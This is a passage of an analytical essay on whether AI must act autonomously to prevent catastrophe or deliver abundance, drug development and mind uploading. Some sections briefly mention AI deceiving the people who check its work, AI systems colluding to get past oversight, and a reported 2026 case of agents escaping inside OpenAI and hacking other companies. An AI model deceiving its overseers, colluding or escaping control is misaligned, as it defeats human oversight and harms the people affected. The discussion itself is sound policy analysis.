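That is slightly worse than getting nothing. The majority would therefore be better off giving the 1% the whole future in exchange for a promise not to create hell. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator as a starting point. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably notice such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

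Yudkowsky also does not propose CEV for an emergency. Arbital recommends that a first advanced AI carry out a limited task, and leaves CEV until the immediate danger has passed. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says a CEV sovereign is far out of reach for a first attempt, and he is only slightly less pessimistic about the alternative, a powerful AI that lets people correct it. So his argument, if it works, shows that people might need such a protector, but not that they could safely build one.

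### Critch and Christiano reply

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that merely planning a pivotal act makes the danger worse. If rival companies learn that one company intends to shut them down by force, they have a reason to race ahead and act first. The company would also have to hire people willing to attack other people's property. Critch expects such people to distrust outsiders and eventually one another, and to feel pressure to use a powerful AI before rivals can defend themselves.

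Critch agrees that if the world lets unsafe projects continue, one of them will probably cause human extinction. But he sees no reason why the first company to build AGI must stop the others itself. Before it gets that far, the company will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders can then help to regulate. Critch wants humanity to have an emergency tool for disabling hardware that runs an out-of-control AI, but he objects to AI companies being the ones who plan to build the tool.

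*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) describes how many institutions could reach the same result together. Its example is an "AI immune system", which would combine a far more secure internet with devices that can disable equipment running rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and approved a part, so that nobody had to change the whole world at once.

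Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this only sounds less frightening because it is vague. Critch hadn't said who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, or what would happen to countries that refused. These are fair questions, and a shared process could still involve a lot of coercion. But consent matters, because states that have agreed to inspections have much less reason to panic than states that suspect a company of planning an attack on their data centres.

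Another commenter says that people favour pivotal acts because they doubt anyone can persuade bodies such as the United Nations in time, not because they are making a logical error. Whether such bodies can be persuaded in time seems to be the main disagreement, and it is about politics more than AI.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, shares much of this pessimism. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says that the world may well respond badly even if everyone accepts the danger, and that an agreement not to build powerful AI would be very difficult. But he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that a company with enough power to shut down its rivals could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond.

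Christiano expects well-aligned AI to reduce the danger through many ordinary contributions. It could speed up alignment research and produce convincing demonstrations of what unaligned AI might do. It could also use up what he calls the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might exploit to grow explosively. This presumably includes unguarded computers and profitable work that nobody else is doing.

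Small contributions can add up to a large one. If the annual risk of catastrophe were 10%, four independent measures that each removed 30% of the remaining risk would cut it to about 2.4% and raise the chance of surviving 20 years from 12% to 61%. None of the four would count as pivotal under Arbital's definition, which excludes even a rise from 50% to 51% in the chance of a good future. A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* objects that the term creates an artificial gap between heroic actions and all others.

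However, a risk of 2.4% a year is still intolerable if it never ends. Christiano's approach has to provide enough time for a lasting solution, and Yudkowsky doubts that it would provide more than a year or so. The example also assumes that the measures work independently. If one deceptive AI could defeat all four, they would offer much less protection.

### Whether governments could act first

Yudkowsky now campaigns for governments to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide, as he and Soares urge in their 2025 book. This is only a partial reversal, because *AGI Ruin* already made one exception to its claim that restraint only buys time. The exception was a complete stop to progress in both computer hardware and AI software across the whole Earth. Such a halt would be drastic, but governments could impose it without using a powerful AI.

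In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published on the book's anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) review a year that supplied some of the evidence Critch hoped would persuade outsiders. They report that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and reached the internet, and that agents hacked other companies in July. OpenAI gave a public account only at the end of July, and they call that account partial. The delay is a problem for Critch's plan, which relies on companies to show outsiders what their systems can do.

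In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for limits on the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, but said that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. He was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and had published a proposal for preventing AGI the year before. Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another "warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argued that warnings from the companies' own leaders make work on international law urgent.

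There is public support too. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. All this makes persuasion harder to dismiss as hopeless. But Bostrom points out that the superpowers recognized the danger of nuclear war for decades and still achieved only limited disarmament, so a speech at the United Nations is weak evidence that a treaty will follow soon.

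A halt and technical defences can also support each other. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that safety depends on three things: progress in making AI safe, the ability to measure risk, and the ability to restrain AI development. Even a short delay would help if researchers used it to improve the first two. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.)

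### Help that people can check

Yudkowsky claims that AI help people can check is always too weak, because if people can fully understand a plan's effects, the AI that made it must be weaker than they are in that field. This inference often fails because people can check solutions they could never have found, such as a 20-move solution to a scrambled Rubik's Cube. Christiano says that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field of research and development.

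The relevant question is whether this is true of work that protects people. Four kinds of defensive tool suggest that it often is.

**Cybersecurity.** According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, Anthropic found in March 2026 that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state, and in April the company announced Project Glasswing to prevent a security crisis. Finding a flaw in millions of lines of code is hard. Once an AI has found one, engineers can confirm it on an isolated copy of the software, then write and test a fix.

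For biosecurity, Bostrom suggests better outbreak monitoring, better air filters, background checks in some laboratories, and a few closely watched companies to make DNA to order. An AI could help design the filters, and people could measure how well they work. It could also help spot an outbreak early, and people could send doctors to investigate. The background checks and the control of DNA production depend more on laws than on AI.

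**Verification.** josefely surveys methods that the United States and China could use to check that both had slowed down. For example, AI could search satellite images for undeclared data centres, and inspectors could visit the suspicious sites. If the AI were wrong about a site, the inspectors would have made an unnecessary trip.

An AI could draft thousands of treaties, and each government could judge whether a draft served its interests. This would shorten some of the negotiating delays that Bostrom lists, such as working out details and answering objections. It would help little when a government refuses to sign because of opposition at home.

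In each case people can check a single result but usually can't check whether they have done enough. If a program has 100 serious flaws and engineers repair 95, an attacker with a 20% chance of finding each remaining flaw still has a 67% chance of finding at least one. Repairing 99 would cut that to 20%. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification could rule out whole classes of flaws, but only if the specification covers everything that matters.

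Commenters on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* disagree about how secure computer systems can be made. One says that engineers can already build systems that are effectively impossible to hack, using fixed programs, spare hardware and very limited outside connections. Another replies that a system that watches for rogue AI can't be so simple, because it has to process many kinds of data and accept regular updates. Both could be right, since a power station might run on simple, locked-down controls while the network that looks for intruders remains vulnerable.

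Yudkowsky also warns that an AI may try to deceive the people who check its work. A second AI isn't necessarily a safeguard, because the two might secretly cooperate. Simple tools such as proof checkers are safer because, although they can have bugs, they can't collude with the AI. Arbital considers an oracle that only reports whether chosen theorems have machine-checked proofs, and finds no obvious way to save the world with it. That conclusion is reasonable for a device that only does mathematics, but it doesn't cover security repairs, filters or inspections.

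His best example is an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century who saw the design wouldn't have understood why the air came out cold, because they didn't know the physics, but they could still have built one and felt the air. Advice that people can't understand is hardest to judge when the only test is to carry out the whole plan. That would be true of a plan to disable every dangerous AI project on Earth at once, but not of most of the defensive work above.

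Yudkowsky hasn't shown that AI help that people can check is always too weak, and nobody has shown that it is enough. Whether it is enough depends on how quickly dangerous AI spreads and how much easier attack is than defence. Even with excellent tools, people could lose if defenders were slow to use them.

### Attacks faster than people can respond

The argument for autonomy is much stronger once an attack has begun. If malicious software can spread through a network in seconds, a defence that waits for a person to read an alert will fail. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* describes the same time pressure in missile defence. A military might launch its defences automatically and let people recall them after a false alarm. But an attacker could forge the recall message, so designers have a reason to make recall difficult, and then nobody may be able to stop a mistaken launch.

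False alarms are likely to outnumber real attacks. A system that checks for an attack every minute makes about 526,000 checks a year. If one check in a million wrongly detects an attack, the system raises a false alarm roughly every two years. If real attacks come once a decade, about five alarms in six will be false, even if the system catches every attack. An automatic response is therefore acceptable only if people can tolerate it happening by mistake, as they usually could if it disconnected a hospital's billing system for an hour but not if it launched a missile.

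This kind of autonomy is narrow. People can decide beforehand which signs of attack should trigger a response, limit that response to isolating the affected machines, and make it expire unless someone renews it. The system acts without approval during the attack, but it has no authority to choose new goals or extend its own powers.

Such a system might not be enough against a superintelligent attacker that could invent methods nobody had anticipated. The defender might then have to be just as inventive, and people couldn't list its permitted responses in advance. Yudkowsky's argument is most persuasive in this situation, but the situation arises only after someone has built the attacker. The 2026 escapes at OpenAI, by contrast, unfolded over months by Yudkowsky and colleagues' account, so earlier detection and disclosure might have helped more than a faster automatic response.

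## Post-scarcity scenarios and their physical limits

Optimists about AI promise much more than protection from catastrophe, including an end to most disease and goods so cheap that nobody has to work for them. Most of them expect AI to do much of the work by itself. But even a very clever scientist running an experiment on mice has to wait for the mice to respond. How much autonomy could help therefore depends on what share of the work is thinking rather than waiting.

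### A century of biology in a decade

The most detailed optimistic forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He expects "powerful AI" to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He guesses that this progress will include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, reducing cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, curing most mental illness, and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years.

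Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies, and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. People give it tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it completes them on its own, asking for clarification when necessary. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

Amodei credits more than half of all progress in biology to a few major discoveries, roughly one a year, such as mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Amodei infers that a large supply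 of brilliant AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

Amodei argues that AI must work as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, gets them done and invents new ways to measure things, rather than only analysing data. He says it could get the experiments done by controlling laboratory robots or by directing people, as a professor directs graduate students. His forecast therefore needs an AI that sets its own subgoals and works for long stretches without step-by-step approval, but not one that does the physical lab work itself or that nobody can stop. People carrying out the AI's instructions could refuse any of them, although they might end up approving everything if millions of copies were issuing instructions.

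Amodei followed this essay in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which is about risks. According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, he now puts powerful AI one or two years away. On that estimate, the century of biology would arrive between about 2032 and 2038. Teams of AI agents have already worked on proofs for days, which is part of what he described. But agents have done much worse at open-ended research, and Amodei's argument depends on AI that can find the important questions.

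### Robots that build robots

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicts abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He expects AI to produce new insights in 2026 and robots to do useful work in the physical world, perhaps in 2027. In his scenario, once there are enough robots to run a whole supply chain, from mines to trucks to factories, they can build more robots, chip factories and data centres. The cost of intelligence then falls toward the cost of the electricity it uses. The supply chain is the step that needs autonomy, because it can grow quickly only if people don't have to operate it.

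Altman's first predicted date has held up, since AI produced important new mathematics in 2026. By July he believed that the singularity, the point at which technological progress becomes explosively fast, had arrived, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). But a computer can check a proof in minutes, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that robots can soon run a copper mine.

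Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) criticizes Altman for presenting AI as "all upside". That is slightly unfair, because his plan puts solving alignment before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* makes the better objection that Altman's essay reassures readers everything will be fine when, by default, it will not be.

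In the fullest version of the robot scenario, goods are nearly free. AI-controlled robots do nearly all manufacturing and maintenance. They also build power plants, which makes energy cheap and lowers the cost of materials. Factories make buildings in folding modules that fit on a truck. Enthusiasts imagine robots replacing a building in a month and turning an empty field into a city like Hong Kong in a year. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman imagined prices halving every two years for decades. At that rate, a $400,000 house would cost about $390 after 20 years.

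Such growth depends on how quickly robots can multiply. If a million robots doubled their number every year, there would be about a billion after ten years. If each doubling took three years because new mines and power plants take time to build, there would be only about ten million. Nobody could approve every movement of a billion robots, so this scenario does require them to act autonomously from moment to moment. But with one supervisor for every thousand robots, a million people could set production targets and shut down any factory that went wrong.

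### Experiments that intelligence cannot hurry

Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can do. Cells, animals and machinery work at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose among them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. Laws and human habits slow many projects, and physics limits all of them.

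Amodei replies that intelligence can find ways around many of these limits over time. Suppose a treatment needs six rounds of mouse experiments, each lasting four months and depending on the one before. The work takes two years whether one scientist or a million AIs study the results. A better scientist might need only three rounds, which would take a year. Inventing a reliable two-week test on cells would cut the six rounds to 12 weeks. He still thinks some delay is unavoidable, and is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year.

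Genewein and colleagues call a similar limit the "Embodied Bottleneck". If a superintelligence has to form new scientific concepts, it must test them against the physical world, at the speed of chemical reactions, machinery and living things. They doubt, for example, that a language model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. The claim is conditional because nobody knows how far AI can go with existing concepts. They also note that a more capable AI may need fewer experiments.

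*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that any superintelligence would have to wait for experiments and that most of its hypotheses would fail. The argument is persuasive for unfamiliar phenomena, but less so where people already have good data, as they did for AlphaFold.

The same limit can also be a reason for autonomy. *Embodied Science* (2026) argues that because discovery requires contact with the physical world, AI should read the instruments, interpret the results and carry out the next experiment in a continuous loop. Such a laboratory could run overnight. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), based on interviews at 12 scientific workplaces, helps explain why this is still rare. Scientists considered their experiments too important to risk an AI's mistakes, their workspaces were awkward places to use AI, and AI lacked the practical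 know-how people gain by doing the work. According to *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen expects a major new kind of job in which people run experiments and gather data for AI.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, put numbers on the problem with a simple formula:

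research time = (compressible time / acceleration) + incompressible time.

Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months in the laboratory, three of which are spent waiting for living things to grow or change. They assume that highly advanced AI would make the mental work 100 times faster and the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster. The project would then take 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time, and the three months of waiting would account for 83% of that.

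Hebenstreit and colleagues say that the most radical acceleration depends on a high level of autonomy. But their formula suggests that some supervision would add little delay. With a month of human review, the project would take 4.6 months, still almost eight times faster than today. If none of the 12 laboratory months could be shortened, the same review would lengthen the project from 12.2 months to 13.2, or by only 8%.

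Existing forms of human approval take much longer than that. Ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average, and the higher figure is longer than the whole accelerated project. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks even though reviewers spent only about six hours on each round. Most of that time is spent waiting for a busy person to start, so institutions could make approval much faster without removing the person.

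The assumed speeds may also be too high, since they come from some of the most impressive published results. Hebenstreit and colleagues showed them to eight senior biomedical researchers. Seven of the eight thought the speeds for generating hypotheses and running experiments were too high, as did all seven who answered about designing experiments. The sample was small, and none of the researchers had worked with an AI of the kind described. Still, their doubts about hypotheses matter for Amodei's forecast, which relies on AI having much better ideas.

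### One drug, with and without instant discovery

A new drug also has to pass human trials. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated in their 2016 study *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* that a successful drug takes an average of 96.8 months to get from its first human trial to approval. It takes 19.8 months to reach the second phase of trials, another 30.3 to reach the third, 30.7 more to reach the application for approval, and a further 16 to get the regulator's decision.

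Hebenstreit and colleagues put the earlier stage, from discovery to a candidate ready for safety testing, at five to six years or more. Insilico Medicine reported completing this stage in 18 months for its lung-scarring drug. The table combines these figures, using 66 months for conventional discovery. Its last two rows use nine months for trials and approval, which is Amodei's figure for the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines. The table leaves out the animal safety tests done before human trials.

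| Scenario | Discovery (months) | Human trials and approval (months) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 66 | 97 | 163 months (13.6 years) |
| Discovery at Insilico's speed | 18 | 97 | 115 months (9.6 years) |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 97 | 97 months (8.1 years) |
| Conventional discovery, nine-month trials | 66 | 9 | 75 months (6.3 years) |
| Instant discovery, nine-month trials | 0 | 9 | 9 months |

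Instant discovery would cut the conventional development time by 40%, but Insilico's method already achieves most of that reduction, so a perfect AI scientist would save only another 18 months. Faster trials, without any help from AI, would bring the drug to patients sooner than instant discovery would.

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and detecting so small a benefit takes a very large trial. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so if one drug needs 3,200 patients, a drug with four times the effect needs about 200, whom a company can recruit much more quickly.

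A strong effect shortens a trial less when the disease develops slowly. COVID-19 was spreading so widely that researchers could compare infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people within months. A trial of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease may have to follow healthy people for years. Amodei concedes that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within his window, people might not know it by then. He hopes for reliable biomarkers, measurements that would show early whether a treatment slows ageing. But researchers would first have to show that a biomarker predicts how long people live, which also takes time.

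The length of trials also determines how often researchers can learn from failure. A decade leaves time for only one attempt if each takes 97 months, but ten if each takes about a year, as Amodei expects for very effective drugs. His forecast therefore depends at least as much on shorter trials as on autonomous laboratories.

The history of CRISPR supports both sides. Cleverer scientists might have avoided much of the 25-year delay before it became a general editing tool in 2012. Companies then took until 2023 to win approval for a treatment that edits cells outside the body. *Welcome to April 27, 2026* reports that a treatment that edits a gene inside the body had its first success in a phase 3 trial in April 2026. Greater intelligence could probably have saved a smaller share of the 14 years between 2012 and 2026.

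Governments could speed up trials without autonomous AI. *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI* describes a future in which a prediction market replaces the American approval process. People bet on whether a drug is safe and effective, and insurers compete to cover the liability. Such a market might gather expert opinion quickly, but traders would still need trial results to know whether a drug worked. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) are nearly as optimistic as Amodei, and expect AI to bring a century of technological development in less than a decade. But they too expect less acceleration in drug development, and think that the limited speed of human thought and institutional schedules will continue to delay important decisions.

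### Why a working invention spreads slowly

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend this argument to the whole economy in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. In a talk about the essay, Narayanan describes four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people start to use them, and then organisations and laws adapt.

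Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives air traffic control as an example of slow adoption. It still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems caused by failing to modernise it have become obvious. Waymo's driverless taxis have also spread slowly despite their safety record, and in mid-2026 they served only a handful of American urban areas. More autonomy would not help them spread, because they already drive themselves.

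Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI cannot remove such limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside the AI. In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) maintains that their framework is correct unless there is a sudden break with the past, such as AI that rapidly builds better AI, and says he is not very worried about that possibility. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), he predicts that AI will do every task that people can specify precisely. People will keep the tasks they can't specify, because they will not trust AI with "unknown unknowns". Narayanan thus concedes a great deal about what AI will be able to do, and his case for slow change depends more on what people decide to hand over.

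Electricity couldn't redesign a factory to make use of itself, but an AI agent could rewrite a hospital's software, train the staff and prepare the legal paperwork. Autonomous AI might therefore spread faster than earlier inventions, though it still couldn't make the hospital's board accept the plan or make a regulator read the paperwork sooner. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the essay it responds to is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why air traffic control has been so slow to adopt new technology.

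Such delays affect both supervised and autonomous AI. If a hospital needs three years to adopt a new system, a few extra weeks of human review during its development will hardly matter to patients.

### What robots cannot make cheap

Post-scarcity requires most things to be very cheap, not free. Robots could plausibly achieve this for things that factories can copy, such as clothes, furniture and off-patent medicines, but housing is harder to make cheap.

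Suppose a $400,000 house includes $120,000 for land, $100,000 for materials, $130,000 for construction work, and $50,000 for permits, fees and finance. If robots did the construction for free, the house would cost $270,000. If they also made the materials for free, it would cost $170,000. Altman recognised this limit in his 2021 essay, since his example of a very cheap house stood on land the buyer already owned.

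The final price could be higher than $170,000. Buyers who had been ready to spend $400,000 would have money left over, and in a popular city they would use it to outbid one another for land. Landowners would then receive much of the savings from using robots. But on the edge of a small town with plenty of empty land, the house would become cheaper. Robots could also put up taller buildings in the city, but only if planners and neighbours allowed it.

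Status is scarce for a different reason. Only a tenth of people can live in the most desirable tenth of homes, and a national team has the same number of places however productive the economy becomes. People who want such things will keep competing for them, and many may work longer to win.

Cheap production also doesn't guarantee that everyone can buy the product. Someone who loses a job to a robot may be unable to afford even a cheap house. Altman proposed in 2021 to tax land and large companies and give the proceeds to every adult. Adopting such a tax is a political decision that people can make without autonomous AI.

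Amodei's economic forecast falls well short of post-scarcity. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year. Over ten years, that would raise average output in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 a person to about $12,400 if the population stayed the same. That would be an extraordinary improvement, but output per person would still be only a sixth of today's American level, and even at that level most people have to work.

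### Whether narrower tools are enough

Some critics of AGI accept most of these promised benefits but think people can get them more safely. The writer Karl von Wendt argues in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* (2023) that many specialised AIs, working with people, could bring self-driving cars, automated production and cures for most diseases. A system like AlphaFold needs no model of the world that includes itself, so he expects that it will never develop goals such as self-preservation. He quotes Altman, who told an interviewer at the time that "maybe we never build AGI but we just make humans super great."

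Von Wendt concedes that narrow systems might be harder and more expensive to develop, and that together they would be no match for a superintelligence that improved itself. He also concedes that they could help someone build terrible weapons, or interact in ways that amounted to an AGI. He still favors them because he believes nobody will know how to align AGI in time, so the realistic alternative is a disaster. Someone more hopeful about alignment would give much more weight to the extra cost and delay.

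The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre, replied to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that tool AI could deliver nearly everything people are excited about, including new medicines and fewer road deaths. He defined a tool as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals, a definition that includes driverless cars. His claim is easier to defend than Karnofsky's because it allows a system to act by itself within a limited job.

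Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) locates the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly capable but narrow, and it does nothing by itself. A driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot that answers questions is general but takes few actions. Aguirre wants to develop systems that lack at least one of the three properties and prevent those that combine them all.

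Amodei's virtual biologist is intelligent, general and autonomous. Making it less intelligent would defeat its purpose. Making it less general might cause it to miss some of the connections between distant facts that Amodei expects to produce discoveries. Limiting its autonomy may reduce its usefulness least, because a person could approve each round of experiments while the AI would be waiting for cells or patients anyway. But this limit would be hard to enforce, since a company could build an approved adviser and turn it into an agent soon afterwards.

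### Which goods need an AI that acts

AI needs little autonomy outside the computer to advance medicine. AI agents can search the literature and design molecules without asking permission, because a poor idea does no harm until someone tests it. People can then choose which experiments and trials to run, which takes little time compared with the trials themselves. Some treatments, such as automated insulin delivery, must act without approval, but only within a narrow task. The case for more autonomy would be stronger if cell models or simulations replaced most slow experiments, since human review would then take up a larger share of the time.

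An AI adviser could design better solar cells, batteries or reactors. Builders would still need materials, land, permits and grid connections, and so would an autonomous AI. Running a grid requires some automatic action, but engineers already use automatic switches for this and can limit an AI controller in much the same way.

Education needs the least autonomy from AI. A good tutor explains an idea, asks a question and adjusts to the answer, and a chatbot can do all of this in conversation. The student still has to do the learning, and children will still take years to grow up. An AI that enrolled students or ordered their books would save schools some work but add little to the value of education.

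The case that AI must act autonomously is strongest for material plenty, because producing it would take so many robots that people could not approve most of what they did. But a shoe factory can run without workers and still make only the shoes that people have ordered. Making goods nearly free would require a very large number of such factories, along with the mines and power plants to supply them, and communities would have to agree to live beside all of these.

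## Mind uploading

Some people hope that AI will make it possible to scan a human brain and run the mind on a computer, where it would not age and could be backed up. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists uploading among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop quickly, along with the means to end ageing and disease.

Amodei thinks mind uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles will probably delay it beyond the five to ten years in which he expects a century of progress in biology. If he is right, people who are already old may see a superintelligence as their only chance to upload. Uploading would then be a clear example of a benefit that depends on extremely capable AI, but it would not follow that the AI must act autonomously.

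### From a brain to a running program

Whole-brain emulation, as researchers call mind uploading, means reproducing the processes inside a person's brain as well as their behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation, because it reproduced the brain's processes, would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

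Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for mind uploading in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They argue that people could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, but would need a complete list of its parts and connections, and rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. Software can already imitate an old computer this way, by reproducing its processor and memory without modelling the currents in its circuits.

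| Step | What it involves | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Fixing the brain with chemicals so that its fine structure survives | Common for small samples; a whole human brain leaves much less room for damage |
| Scan | Slicing the brain and imaging every synapse (a junction between neurons) | Whole brains of fruit flies and young zebrafish; about a cubic millimetre of mouse and human cortex |
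| Trace the wiring | Following each neuron through the images and listing its connections | Complete for a worm and the fruit fly |
| Infer how each cell behaves | Working out from the scan how each neuron responds to its inputs | Unsolved |
| Simulate | Running all the neurons together | Insect-sized networks on one graphics chip; human-sized tests with very simple neurons |
| Supply a body or environment | Giving the emulation senses and something to control | Basic versions for worms and flies |

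The plan works only if some of the brain's detail doesn't matter. In a computer, the exact voltage in a wire doesn't matter as long as it counts as a 0 or a 1. Sandberg and Bostrom call this "scale separation", and nobody knows at what level it occurs in the brain, if it does. At the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most experts guessed that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the chemical concentrations inside them. If there is no suitable level, Sandberg and Bostrom say, whole-brain emulation is infeasible. That would be a fact about brains that greater intelligence could not change.

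Inferring how each cell behaves is hard because the brain is dead by the time anyone scans it. A wiring diagram, or "connectome", shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that the diagram omits the exact strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal crosses it and the electrical properties of each neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats scanning as largely independent of the other technical problems, so a better microscope may do little to help infer how cells behave.

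Researchers can measure how neurons behave in a living animal, but no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In mice, they can record at most about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend starting with worms, fish and flies, where researchers can study both wiring and activity. If researchers learned to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, they could apply the method to brains too large to record.

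### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in this detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, each side of the cube is 100,000 points long, so the cube has 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ points. At two bytes per point, the images take up two petabytes.

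Zanichelli and colleagues say that a cubic millimetre is 0.2% of a mouse brain and 0.00007% of a human brain. The volumes are therefore 1/0.002 = 500 cubic millimetres for the mouse brain and 1/0.0000007 ≈ 1.4 million cubic millimetres for the human brain. The last column assumes the best compression they report, which shrinks the data by a factor of 128.

| Tissue | Volume (mm³) | Images (terabytes) | After compression (terabytes) |
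|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped sample | 1 | 2,000 | 16 |
| Mouse brain | 500 | 1 million | 7,800 |
| Human brain | 1.4 million | 2.8 billion | 22 million |

These results match Zanichelli and colleagues' own estimates of about one million terabytes for a mouse and 2 to 2.8 billion for a human.

Tracing the neurons may be harder than storing the images. Software did most of the tracing for FlyWire, the first complete connectome of an adult fly brain, but according to Mineault, people spent 33 person-years correcting its errors. The fly brain has about 140,000 neurons and a human brain has about 86 billion, so at the same rate, correcting a human map would take 20 million person-years. It would probably take more, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. Newer AI has cut some important kinds of error by a factor of ten or more. Even if it reduced the human work a thousandfold,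 20,000 person-years would remain.

Recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, the same work on a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost could fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, and puts the budget threshold for a human connectome at $100 billion.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, which would fit on about 4,500 to 9,000 graphics chips with 288 gigabytes each. Human neurons may need more memory, and the chips would have to exchange data very quickly. But according to the 2025 summary, the main barrier to better emulations is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

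### What the virtual flies reproduced

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked toward a banana, stopped to clean dust off itself, then began to eat. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that supports research on brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes much more modest claims.

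Eon connected an existing model of the fly's brain to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. When the body touched sugar, the software activated taste neurons in the brain model. Activity then spread through about 50 million connections, and if it reached certain output neurons, the virtual fly began to feed. The software passed signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds.

The brain model supplied simple commands such as "turn" or "go forward", and separate controllers, which had learned to imitate real flies, converted them into steps. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from its brain to its body, and Eon used only a few of them. The virtual fly's vision hardly affected what it did. Learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing.

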